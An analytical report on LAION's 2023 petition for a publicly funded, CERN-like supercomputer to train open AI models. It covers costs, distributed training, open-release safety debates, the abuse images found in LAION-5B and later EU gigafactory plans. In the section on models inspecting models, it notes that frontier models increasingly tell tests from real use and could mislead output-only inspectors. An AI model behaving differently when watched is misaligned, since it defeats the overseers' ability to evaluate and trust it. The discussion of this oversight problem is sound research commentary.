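# LAION's 2023 petition for a CERN-like facility for open-source AI

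## What did LAION ask governments to build, and why?

On 29 March 2023 LAION, a German nonprofit that makes open datasets and models for AI research, opened a petition titled *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) on the website openPetition. LAION asked the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia to fund an international supercomputing centre with at least 100,000 accelerators, which are chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), built for training and running AI models. The centre would train foundation models, which are large models that learn from broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks, and release them for anyone to use. LAION based the proposal on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund jointly.

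LAION calls a model open-source when its weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), code and training data are all released. Many models that people call open are only open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights but the developer may keep the data and code private. LAION wanted all three released so that researchers could see what a model had learned from.

### A network that borrowed its computers

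LAION stands for Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network. Its co-founder Christoph Schuhmann, who teaches physics and computer science in Hamburg, described its history to MLcon, a machine learning conference series. After OpenAI presented its image generator DALL-E in early 2021, Schuhmann asked on several chat servers what people would need to build an open equivalent. They had code but no data. Volunteers therefore extracted images, along with the captions in the pages' code, from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages. They then removed poor matches using CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits an image. In three months they collected 413 million pairs. The next dataset, LAION-5B, held more than five billion pairs and was used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to *LAION Roars*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI,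 the volunteers assembled LAION-5B for roughly $10,000.

Training models on such data costs far more than collecting it. Jenia Jitsev, another co-founder and LAION's scientific director, works at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in western Germany. In Helmholtz's *Artificial Intelligence for All!*, Jitsev's colleague Mehdi Cherti explained that pre-training on even a comparatively small scale quickly takes 300,000 GPU hours, or 34 years on a single chip. LAION owned no hardware that could do this. It trained models in its OpenCLIP series, the open counterpart to CLIP, on JUWELS, a Jülich supercomputer with about 4,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs. Together with the Montreal institute Mila, it obtained 6 million GPU hours on Summit, an American government machine. The start-up Stability AI also let LAION's members use idle GPUs on a cluster of 4,000 and later 5,600, but could reclaim them. So LAION could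 make a world-class dataset with volunteers and little money, but had to ask a donor or a public computing centre for the computing time to train models on it.

### Two texts, one day

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The company's technical report gave no useful information on the model's size, architecture or training data, as the journalist Silke Hahn wrote in *Open-source AI* for the German technology site heise. The same month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter (the pause letter) asking laboratories to pause training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months. LAION offered its petition as the alternative.

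LAION published two versions of the petition on the same day. Supporters signed the one on openPetition. The other appeared on LAION's own blog, where *Petition for keeping up the progress tempo on AI research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes the same facility in almost the same words. On openPetition, LAION wrote of a technological monopoly of large corporations "such as Microsoft, OpenAI, and Google", but it left out the names on the blog. The blog version is more polite to the pause letter's signatories, calling a pause "understandable but untenable" rather than "misguided", but more certain of the harm, stating that a pause "will be" rather than "might be" detrimental to safety and progress. It also invites "other willing countries" to join, and it objects to impeding "public AI development" rather than AI development in general, which narrows the complaint to the harm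 that a pause would do to researchers who publish their work.

### Why public, and why open

LAION wrote that universities, government agencies and whole nations were coming to rely on a few corporations that operate with little transparency or public accountability. It was worried about the form of access, not just reliance on private suppliers, which is common among states and would not alone justify a new international institution. Customers of GPT-4 never hold the model. They send queries to the company's servers through an application programming interface (API) and receive answers. Schuhmann told Hahn that it would be risky for the world's population to depend on a few corporations' opaque offerings through a single API, and Hahn noted that providers can alter a model's behaviour without their customers' knowledge. Providers can also refuse a task or close an account. Schuhmann gave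 MLcon the hypothetical example of a provider permanently blocking a user because a request might compete with a Microsoft product, and nothing about an API would prevent this.

An API also prevents outsiders from seeing what data a model was trained on. Jitsev complained in the Helmholtz interview that they cannot reproduce a company's published results or check whether a model has the reported abilities.

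LAION relied on the price of computing to argue that governments should pay. Jitsev told Hahn that only machines such as JUWELS and Summit let academics work at the scales where AI research becomes interesting, and that even these were too small beside what the industrial laboratories had. Schuhmann gave a commercial reason a few weeks later, in an interview that Hahn reported in *Top researchers on the AI Act*. He said it was illusory to think that a developer could recover the cost of training a foundation model by selling access to it. He left open whether this held for the American cloud companies with their worldwide platforms. If those companies can recover their costs, the market does supply foundation models, and the case for public money has to rest on openness and independence alone.

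Open release would let organisations outside the laboratories benefit too. A small company or a city administration could take a finished model, fine-tune it (train it further on its own material) and keep control of both the weights and the data. Jitsev cited Linux as a precedent, a free operating system that many firms now build on and help to finance. Jitsev said licences could even allow closed variants, as long as the foundation stayed open. Taxpayers would have to pay the initial cost.

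Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023), an opinion piece by Alek Tarkowski, distinguishes two senses in which LAION wanted to democratize AI: democratic oversight of its development and open access to the technology itself. Either is possible without the other, since a parliament could supervise a laboratory that publishes nothing and a company can publish a model without public oversight. Open access alone would address most of LAION's argument about dependence, because a ministry could replace a foreign API with any sufficiently good open model, whoever had paid for it. Oversight addresses a separate complaint, that a few managers decide what to build without a public mandate. Open access limits that oversight, because elected bodies can choose what the centre trains but cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

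### The facility and its rules

The petition describes a facility with "a diverse array of machines", run by experts in machine learning and supercomputing and overseen by "democratically elected institutions" in the participating nations. The facility's models would handle text, images, audio, video and program code, and researchers could inspect the training data. It would also include safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biology. LAION did not say how the participating states would divide costs, votes or computing time, or who would decide if they disagreed about releasing a model.

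Schuhmann gave some details in April 2023, when Smith (2023), in *‘Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI’*, interviewed him for the European technology outlet Sifted. Politicians and scientists would elect a "well-curated board of directors" made up of AI professors, open-source researchers and representatives of medium-sized business. The board would decide quickly, "without years of bureaucracy", who could use the machine, provided that applicants passed "basic security checks". This is less democratic than the petition's wording suggests. Voters would elect politicians, who would choose the board together with scientists, and the board's members would come from the groups most likely to apply for computing time. Research councils work in much the same way, and the arrangement may be good enough for allocating GPU hours, but it is harder to defend as a way of giving the public a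 say in which models should exist.

Schuhmann had been stricter about openness in the MLcon interview, which took place before the petition. He proposed a "CERN for AI" that anyone could use on two conditions. Experts, some from the open-source community, would review each project, and users would have to release all their results, including papers, datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), under a fully open-source licence. Companies could still fine-tune models on their own computers and keep that part private. The second condition distinguishes the plan from a subsidised cloud service, since a firm that trained a model on the public machine would have to share that model with its competitors.

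LAION wanted the facility to run day to day like BigScience, in which many research groups trained the language model BLOOM on a single French supercomputer, Jean Zay. Researchers in different places would share a machine housed at one site. Groups would apply for time as they do at any computing centre, and large joint projects would get priority.

### One site or several?

Jitsev had an engineering reason for putting the facility in one place. By outside estimates, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 for several weeks on about 25,000 A100 GPUs, some six times as many as JUWELS had. During training, chips exchange updates several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains, and every connection between them adds a fixed delay. Jitsev told Hahn that this delay is around 100 nanoseconds per hop inside one machine with a fast network, and several orders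 of magnitude longer outside it. Training GPT-4 on five machines with 5,000 GPUs each would be at least ten times slower and might take more than a year.

Bernhard Schölkopf, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen and chairman of the European research network ELLIS, doubted that EU countries would agree quickly on a common site. He also thought that if there were only one facility, a single project could occupy it for months. He therefore wanted several clusters, each with a "critical mass" of computing, on the scale of Leonardo, a large supercomputer in Italy.

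The two positions differ less than they seem to. Jitsev wanted up to 100,000 GPUs partly so that several groups could run large experiments in parallel, and separate experiments can run at different sites. Each of four sites with 25,000 GPUs could have trained a model the size of GPT-4. But if Jitsev was right about latency, the four sites could not have trained one much larger model together. Schuhmann also thought that 25,000 GPUs would not be enough to stay at the forefront.

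Work from 2025 and 2026 has weakened that premise. *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes a hypothetical training run across 23 American sites connected by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. Each site holds a copy of the model, processes part of each batch of data and exchanges results with the others once per batch. The traffic that needs nanosecond delays stays inside the buildings. Light in fibre takes 5 microseconds per kilometre, so the delay over the whole network is about 24 milliseconds, while each batch takes nearly 5 seconds to process. Two centres 1,000 kilometres apart would have a delay of 5 milliseconds between them. That is 50,000 times Jitsev's 100 nanoseconds, but it hardly matters if it occurs once every few seconds.

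Bandwidth is the harder constraint. Epoch AI's example model has 72 trillion parameters (weights), and its links would need 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. But the network would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the price of the data centres, and would lengthen training by at most 5%. Companies have started to link data centres this way. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes dedicated fibre between its new AI sites. They are in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Latency still affects the design of each building, where Microsoft stacks its chips on two floors to shorten the cables, but its largest jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any one building. According to Shilov's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026), the same limits now push clusters of the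 size LAION proposed past single data centres across the industry.

Public computing centres may not have private fibre of that kind. For them the more relevant advance is a family of methods that began with DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in late 2023, some months after Jitsev spoke. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. It then sends a coordinator the change in its weights since the last exchange, and the coordinator averages these changes and applies the result to the shared model as one large step. In the newest version the sites no longer wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that this version matches ordinary training on benchmarks for models of up to 9 billion parameters. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, also describes a 12-billion-parameter model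 that the team trained across four American regions, over links that existing internet connections between data centres could roughly provide. Training finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronization. This result also supports Jitsev, because it shows that splitting a run slows it by an order of magnitude with the standard method and ordinary links.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained on volunteers' machines over ordinary internet links, with results broadly competitive with those of centrally trained models of similar size. But Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest completed runs of this type used about a thousandth of the computing behind frontier models. Each added site also makes training less efficient, though going from one site to eight is only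 about as harmful as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5, a loss that a handful of public centres could tolerate.

The closest thing to a test of Schölkopf's arrangement took place in the United States. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) reports that three nuclear weapons laboratories jointly trained language models of up to 70 billion parameters on their separate supercomputers, which used chips from different makers. They exchanged only model weights over the network. The laboratories further trained Meta's Llama 3 models, which is easier than training from scratch, and they met barriers that had not appeared in pilots.

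Jitsev's argument for a single site was sound for the methods of spring 2023, but a single site is no longer necessary. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus where they can get enough power, because long links add engineering work and points of failure. A group of governments would have to weigh that convenience against the difficulty of agreeing on a host country.

### The price

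LAION put no price in the petition. Schuhmann named several elsewhere, including one in his undated slide deck *Democratizing AI through community organizing*. In the deck, he asks the EU to provide the machine to companies and researchers the way it provides roads, electricity and water.

| Where Schuhmann gave the figure | Size of the machine | Price | Price per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLcon, before the petition | not stated | €1 billion | n/a |
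| Smith, April 2023 | not stated | $1–5 billion | $10,000–50,000, if for 100,000 GPUs |
| Hahn, spring 2023 | 25,000 GPUs | about €2 billion | €80,000 |
| Schuhmann, undated slides | 100,000 GPUs | about $5 billion | $50,000 |

At €80,000 per GPU, 100,000 GPUs would cost €8 billion, well above the top of the range that Schuhmann gave Sifted. This simple scaling ignores discounts for large orders and any change in chip prices, so the price in a real tender could be considerably higher or lower.

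Epoch AI's later prices allow a rough check of these estimates. Its hypothetical network would need about $150 billion of server racks and $90 billion of buildings for 3.7 million GPUs, or about $65,000 per GPU. At that rate, a centre of the size LAION proposed would cost about $6.5 billion, with much newer chips than the A100. Schuhmann's $5 billion looks somewhat low on that basis, and $1 billion would pay for about a quarter of the server hardware. These sums exclude electricity, staff and replacement chips, which LAION would need regularly to keep its accelerators "state-of-the-art".

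## Would a public facility for open models make AI safer?

LAION proposed the facility as a safer alternative to a pause. It argued in the petition that a pause would drive research into secrecy, that outsiders find faults sooner when they have a model's weights, code and data, and that secured laboratories could study the most dangerous work. In interviews, Schuhmann added that a well-meaning majority with strong AI could contain everyone else, and Jitsev said that open models could learn to inspect other models. These arguments rest on different evidence, and some are much stronger than others.

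### Would a pause have hidden the work?

Schuhmann and colleagues wrote that during a pause, corporate or state actors would "make advancements in the dark" while public researchers lost the ability to scrutinize advanced systems. Schuhmann told Smith that legislating a slowdown was a "lost battle" because companies such as OpenAI would continue their research even if they could not release the results.

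Evasion is a real problem for any pause, because governments can notice a product launch more easily than a training run. The claim about public researchers is weaker. The pause letter covered only models stronger than GPT-4, and academics had no machine large enough to train one. They could have kept studying every model they already had, and the pause would mainly have stopped LAION's proposed centre from training a successor to GPT-4. OpenAI had also kept GPT-4's design and data secret even though no pause was in force.

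Schuhmann had a better argument about preparation. He told MLcon that if only a few large laboratories held image generators, the technology would mature in the background until it leaked or someone replicated it, and universities would have had no chance to look for problems. Replication has been quick. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. According to the report, there was no known, confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights up to December 2025. If others will soon match a closed model anyway, outsiders should study such models early, though this does not show that they need a public download to do so.

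### Finding faults in the open

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, open release lets more people test a model, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find its flaws. Some research is impossible without the weights, such as interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). The same paper adds that weights alone are not enough to reproduce a model's training, which supports LAION's demand for data and code as well.

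In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued early on for holding some models back. They accepted that open release had brought large net benefits so far, but expected that some models would soon be too dangerous to release, at least initially. In ordinary software, openness helps defenders more than attackers. They argued that flaws in foundation models take more time and money to research, that fixing a flaw once it is found is often not straightforward, and that the developer cannot make users install the fix. Hahn pointed out that even ordinary open software has had serious failures, such as the one in Log4J, a widely used logging library.

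Seger and colleagues proposed staged release, in which a developer gives a model to progressively larger groups, and structured access, in which vetted researchers and auditors examine it without a public download. When a company runs structured access, outsiders depend on its goodwill. A public centre could grant access as a right, which would secure much of the benefit LAION wanted. But vetting would shut out people like LAION's founders. The volunteer who built the server that coordinated its first large data collection was 15 years old.

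### The abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION's largest dataset, LAION-5B, has already tested the argument for outside scrutiny. It contained links to images rather than the images themselves, and anyone could download it. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports that LAION's leaders had known since 2021 that their data might include child sexual abuse material. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had flagged some of the images in online forums since April 2023.

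David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, began investigating that September, after an outsider who suspected that the dataset contained such images had failed to get anyone to act. Thiel described the method to Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The team did not view the images. It took links that LAION's own classifier had marked as probably explicit and submitted them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches. The team then searched the dataset for similar images and scanned those too. It also used a classifier to look for abuse images not yet on any list, and compared exact fingerprints in LAION's metadata with a database from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

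*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known instances of CSAM. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected images, of which outside bodies had validated 1,008. About 30% of the links checked were already dead, so earlier models may have been trained on more of these images.

LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its findings. LAION (2024) complained that it had heard of them from the press only a day in advance, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months. The complaint is fair, because security researchers normally warn the organisation concerned first. LAION then checked its records against 14 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre, 2.2 million from Britain's Internet Watch Foundation and a further list from Thiel.

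| Source of the fingerprints | Matching links in LAION-5B |
|---|---|
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 1,714 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 18 |
| All lists, without duplicates | 2,236 |

The 2,236 links include the 1,008 that Stanford found. LAION deleted them all and on 30 August 2024 released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, which has 5.5 billion pairs. LAION called 2,236 an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead. The bound covers only material that child protection organisations already knew about, because a list of fingerprints cannot match an image that nobody has reported. Thiel guessed that the true number might be two to five times what Stanford had found.

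Removing the illegal links carried its own risk, because anyone could have identified them by comparing the old and new versions of the dataset. LAION removed tens of millions of other links in the same revision, which hides the illegal ones among them.

The case supports LAION in one important respect. Thiel told Hendrix that the analysis was possible only because LAION had published its data, and he suspected that closed models had the same problem to varying degrees. Google had also made use of this openness. It decided in 2022 not to release its image generator Imagen after an audit of a LAION dataset used to train it found pornography and racist slurs, according to Fortune (2023).

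But Stanford's audit came more than a year after LAION assembled the dataset, and developers had long since copied it and trained models on it, which cleaning the dataset could not change. Thiel thought that most of the harm came from those models, and that probably thousands were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that an old, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion stayed on the model-sharing site Hugging Face until August 2024.

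Checking the dataset before release would have done more good. Thiel said that LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image during the original collection if it had consulted a child safety organisation. LAION now recommends such partnerships to anyone building a dataset from the web. It also made Re-LAION-5B available only to users who state their affiliation and accept conditions, a mild version of the restricted access that Seger and colleagues had proposed. A public centre with permanent staff could check datasets more easily than volunteers could, which supports LAION's plan, though not immediate release.

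### If everyone has a magic wand

Schuhmann told Smith that AI models are more like a magic wand than a weapon. Some people would use them to do harm, but the majority would use them to "empower public security". He compared them to superpowers for MLcon, saying that if everyone had them, everyone could act against the destructive few. Schuhmann also cited computer viruses as a precedent, arguing that despite alarming warnings in the 1990s, they have not swamped the internet, because most users have an interest in keeping it safe.

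This reasoning is based on the number of people, but the damage one attacker can do before others respond matters more. Suppose 100 million people use an open model, one in a million tries to cause mass harm, and defences stop 99% of attempts. One attempt would still succeed. A society can absorb a successful fraud, but an engineered epidemic could kill millions. Computer viruses are also an unusually favourable precedent, because a software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, while a new vaccine takes months.

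Schuhmann's argument therefore depends on defence keeping up with attack. Seger and colleagues expected the balance to shift towards attack as models improved, partly because anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still calls the balance uncertain. In 2025, Google's AI agent Big Sleep reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit a software flaw, the kind of defence Schuhmann had in mind. However, there is little concrete evidence of how well most defensive measures help society withstand AI-enabled attacks.

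Misuse so far does not settle whether such a facility would make AI safer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against taking the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models as evidence of safety. We can learn something from that absence about the models available so far, but very little about stronger ones. Closed models do not prevent misuse either. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions a report that Boko Haram militants plan attacks using mostly closed AI. It also cites an estimate from Britain's AI safety institute that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

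That lag affects the marginal risk of a public centre's releases, meaning the danger they add to what people can already do with existing models and tools. A centre that released models somewhat behind the best available ones would add little risk, and cities and small firms could still run the models independently. Tse and colleagues accordingly recommend light checks for models well below the frontier and the most intensive ones for models beyond it. Schuhmann wanted the centre to be at the forefront, where each release would add the most risk. Small increases in risk can also accumulate over successive releases, so a centre could not judge each model only against the previous one.

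### Safeguards that survive release

Elected overseers cannot recall a model, so any protection has to be in place before release. The most promising method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some without text about dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that could serve medicine or weapons. A list of keywords flagged suspect documents, and in one version a small classifier then selected which of these to drop from the last phase of training. The keyword filter removed 8.42% of documents from the main training phase, and the filtering used less than 1% of the total computation.

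The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, but they did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words), more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand.

These were small models. A filtered model can also still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. Tse and colleagues add that researchers do not yet know which training content produces which capabilities. Filtering may also suit biology better than programming. LAION wanted models that could handle code, and a model that can find security holes in order to repair them can also find them for someone to exploit.

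Still, filtering fits LAION's plan well, because a public centre could choose what to leave out of its models' training data and publish the rest for inspection. It would have to keep the removed documents private, for much the same reason that LAION had to conceal its deleted links.

### Secure laboratories with public results

Filtering would also give the proposed safety laboratories a specific job, because they could hold the unfiltered models. Schuhmann and colleagues wanted internationally renowned experts to carry out high-risk work there under rules set by democratic institutions. The laboratories would study developments that, according to broad scientific consensus, would "predictably have a significant negative impact", and design countermeasures in time. Their results would be open to researchers and the public.

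The comparison with biology is useful but limited. Laboratories at higher biosafety levels contain organisms more strictly, and scientists publish papers about a pathogen without sending samples to everyone who requests them. The AI equivalent would be to publish findings but keep the weights private. LAION's petition is compatible with this, but it calls for open models and public safety results without providing for exceptions to either. Schuhmann's earlier plan would not have allowed this approach, because it required every user of the machine to release all model checkpoints. Findings that explained how a model had helped to design a weapon would also be dangerous to publish.

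A month later, LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* asked for public supercomputers where researchers would test the highest-risk systems in a "sandbox environment with robust security controls". A sandbox is an isolated computing environment. The letter is clearer than the petition because it would contain whole systems. But it leaves open what happens to a system that fails its tests, and who may refuse to release it.

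Both texts rely on "broad scientific consensus" to identify the dangerous cases. In the same letter, LAION objected to the EU's definition of general-purpose AI partly because it lacked such a consensus. If the centre applied that standard to danger, it would not confine a model that only half the experts considered dangerous. Precaution would require the centre to hold back a disputed model until it had evidence that release was acceptable.

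Tse and colleagues, who work for the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, propose the kind of rule that LAION left out. They sort models into green, yellow and red zones, and recommend lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. Developers may release the weights of a green model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested it first, wider access and an API followed, and the company published the weights last.

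That arrangement still leaves the decision with the developer. LAION's elected overseers could make it with a better mandate, but only if the participating states gave them a veto over release and the expertise to use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern, since the risks cross borders as soon as the weights are public. This cross-border risk supports LAION's call for joint oversight, and would also give states outside the project an interest in its release decisions.

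### Models that inspect other models

Jitsev expected the centre's work to produce "a foundation model for AI Safety", which would analyse other models, check them against safety criteria and detect threats in time. Jitsev told Hahn that this was feasible because AI is good at recognising patterns, as in images.

The search through LAION-5B modestly supports the idea, although it concerned data rather than models. LAION's automatic scores helped Thiel's team decide where to look, and another classifier found candidates that were not on any list. Yet LAION's filters had let the illegal links through, and the team still relied on human experts to confirm its results. Inspecting a model is harder. Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. An inspector that sees only a model's answers may therefore be misled. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global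 AI Safety Research Priorities* lists verifying that AI supervisors are trustworthy as an unsolved research problem.

Jitsev's inspection tool would have more information if it could examine a model's weights, but companies would have to grant access to theirs. It would therefore work better on open models than on the closed ones that worried LAION most. Publishing the tool would let outsiders check its results, but it would also let an attacker adjust a harmful model until it passed inspection.

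### Faster research as the danger

Several critics on openPetition objected to the centre's purpose. One, citing a survey by the research group AI Impacts, said that half of machine learning researchers see at least a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. On this view, developers must first learn how to give highly capable systems goals that match human values, and a large new laboratory would leave them less time to do so. Another critic asked why anyone should speed up work on more powerful systems without knowing how to steer a superintelligent one.

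This objection would apply equally to a closed centre. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse than proprietary release does. The effect on this risk depends on how much a centre would speed up the development of stronger models, and how much it would speed up the research needed to control them. LAION replied that companies would advance anyway, so the public might as well have safety researchers with enough computing power to keep pace. That is a reason to give those researchers a large machine, but a poor reason to train ever stronger models on it. LAION did not say how the centre would divide its computing time between safety research and training stronger models.

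Schuhmann illustrated the trade-off to Smith with a hypothetical AI that could cure cancer within five years but whose release carried a 0.001% chance of disaster. Even if the disaster killed all eight billion people, the expected toll would be 80,000 deaths, far fewer than cancer causes in a year. At the critics' figure of 10%, it would be 800 million. Schuhmann's figure is for a single release and the survey's is for AI development as a whole, but the 10,000-fold gap explains much of the disagreement. Schuhmann said that he could not make such a decision alone and that it needed a democratic process.

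## Who backed the petition, who objected, and what followed?

LAION won over some well-known researchers but collected few signatures. The Decoder's *LAION urges open AI models with continued rapid innovation* reported more than 2,000 in the first few weeks, about 1,000 of them from the EU, with over two months still to go. Collection ended on 28 June 2023 with 3,627 signatures, 36% of the goal of 10,000. By comparison, the pause letter drew more than 30,000.

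It is unclear whether any government received the petition. openPetition marks it as failed and says the petitioner did not submit it, yet lists a submission date of 1 June 2023, almost four weeks before collection ended. LAION may have planned to submit it that day and not done so, but openPetition does not explain the date. LAION had addressed the petition to the EU and four countries but named no parliament, ministry or official, so no particular office had to answer.

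### Supporters with a stake

The academic supporters Hahn named included Surya Ganguli, a theoretical physicist at Stanford; Jürgen Schmidhuber, head of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA; Irina Rish, a machine learning professor in Montreal; and Kristian Kersting, an AI professor in Darmstadt. Industry supporters included Joscha Bach of Intel; Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face; and David Ha, head of strategy at Stability AI. Robin Rombach, the main author of Stable Diffusion, also signed.

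Several of them had worked with LAION or profited from its work. Stability AI had lent it GPUs, and Rombach had used its data for Stable Diffusion. Hugging Face hosted prototypes of OpenAssistant, the open chatbot that LAION was building with volunteers. Hugging Face had also started BigScience, the project on which LAION modeled its plan for running the new facility, and had helped Stability AI pay for LAION-5B. Rish and Jitsev had applied together for time on government supercomputers.

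Such ties are normal, since the people who ask for a particle collider are mostly particle physicists. But free large models would have directly helped both companies, and the academics would have been among the first to apply for computing time. Their support is good evidence that researchers lacked computing power, but these interests make it weaker evidence that taxpayers would get value from supplying it.

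Open Future, which campaigns for publicly funded digital infrastructure, had no comparable stake. Tarkowski endorsed the proposal there on 13 April 2023, arguing that states should not only regulate commercial AI but also develop alternatives to it. The philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald, whom Hahn quoted, thought that people should fear losing control to the few managers who make AI systems, not to the algorithms, which have no instinct for power. His view supports LAION's complaint about concentration, but it does not show that a supercomputer is the remedy.

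### Whose data, and which research?

Many of the critics on openPetition objected to how LAION had obtained its data. Artists wrote that LAION had built its datasets from copyrighted and private material without permission, and some wanted regulators to stop it. One critic argued more specifically that the law allowed LAION to use the data only for research, and that LAION had passed it on to companies with commercial interests.

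In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled on part of this dispute. It rejected a photographer's claim against LAION for copying a picture while building a dataset, because German copyright law has an exception for scientific research that covered the copying. The court did not settle whether a company may train a commercial product on the dataset, which was the critic's point.

Another commenter asked what data the facility would use, and feared that the public might pay for a model that someone could turn against it. LAION had promised that researchers could inspect the training data, but it had not said where the data would come from or whether authors could refuse to have their work included. Inspection would let artists find their work in a dataset, but they could not keep it out without a right to refuse. A centre that published its data in full would also give everyone else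 copies of disputed works.

Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher in Oregon, agreed that "we do need a computing facility of the kind proposed" but objected to the research programme. He thought LAION was overselling large language models, which he considered too untruthful for most uses, and he wanted more diverse approaches. People have since put language models to many uses, which weakens that objection, but his argument for diversity has held up better. LAION wanted varied machines but only one family of models, and a centre of that size would have drawn researchers towards whatever ran well on its accelerators.

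### A narrower request to Brussels

Hahn reported that on 28 April 2023, less than a month after the petition opened, LAION sent its open letter to about nine members of the European Parliament. The letter was mainly about the AI Act, the EU law on artificial intelligence that Parliament was then debating. LAION asked Parliament to exempt open-source models from rules written for closed services, and to match obligations to a model's actual risk. Its third request concerned public computing.

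| | Petition, March 2023 | Letter, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | EU, US, UK, Canada, Australia | European Parliament |
| What to build | one international facility | "large-scale supercomputing facilities" in the EU |
| Size | at least 100,000 accelerators | not stated |
| Main purpose | train foundation models and release them | let European researchers study open-source models at large scale |

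The new request was easier to grant because it no longer required five governments to agree, and the plural "facilities" allowed for Schölkopf's several clusters. ELLIS was advocating a "multicenter AI lighthouse" modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, an intergovernmental institute headquartered in Heidelberg. But LAION had also given up much of what made the petition distinctive. It no longer asked for a centre that would produce open models, and a government could have met the new request by enlarging its existing supercomputers.

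The letter attracted institutions that had not backed the petition. ELLIS and the German AI Association, which represents more than 400 companies, both signed as organisations. Antonio Krüger, head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), signed along with 26 other individuals. Some signatories may have cared more about the AI Act than about computers, since lighter rules would help a company that builds on open models even if no public machine were built. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, exempts open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks.

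### From a public laboratory to industrial data centres

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a plan that sounded much like the petition. According to the Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the EU would help finance four AI gigafactories, each with around 100,000 of the latest AI chips. Von der Leyen called this public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI" and promised access for all scientists and companies, "not just the biggest".

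There is no evidence that the petition led to this plan. Neither the Commission's announcement nor EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) mentions it. EuroHPC JU, through which the EU and participating states buy and run supercomputers, selects the sites. The matching figure of 100,000 chips has another explanation, since the Commission described it as about four times what its existing AI centres were getting. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) similarly requires a gigafactory to have three to four times the capacity of Europe's most powerful AI centre, which EuroHPC JU puts at around 24,000 chips, or between 72,000 and 96,000 chips in total. The specifications do mention LAION, but in a list of speed tests.

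By the time the call for tenders opened on 30 July 2026, the plan had grown from four gigafactory sites to as many as seven, in two sizes. Each of the three large sites must have computing capacity equal to at least 100,000 H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip that EuroHPC JU uses as its unit. A large site using chips twice as powerful would need only 50,000 of them. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reported at least 100,000 chips at every site, but the specifications set that minimum only for the large ones.

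| Per site | Four medium sites | Three large sites |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Full size | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| EU money for the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
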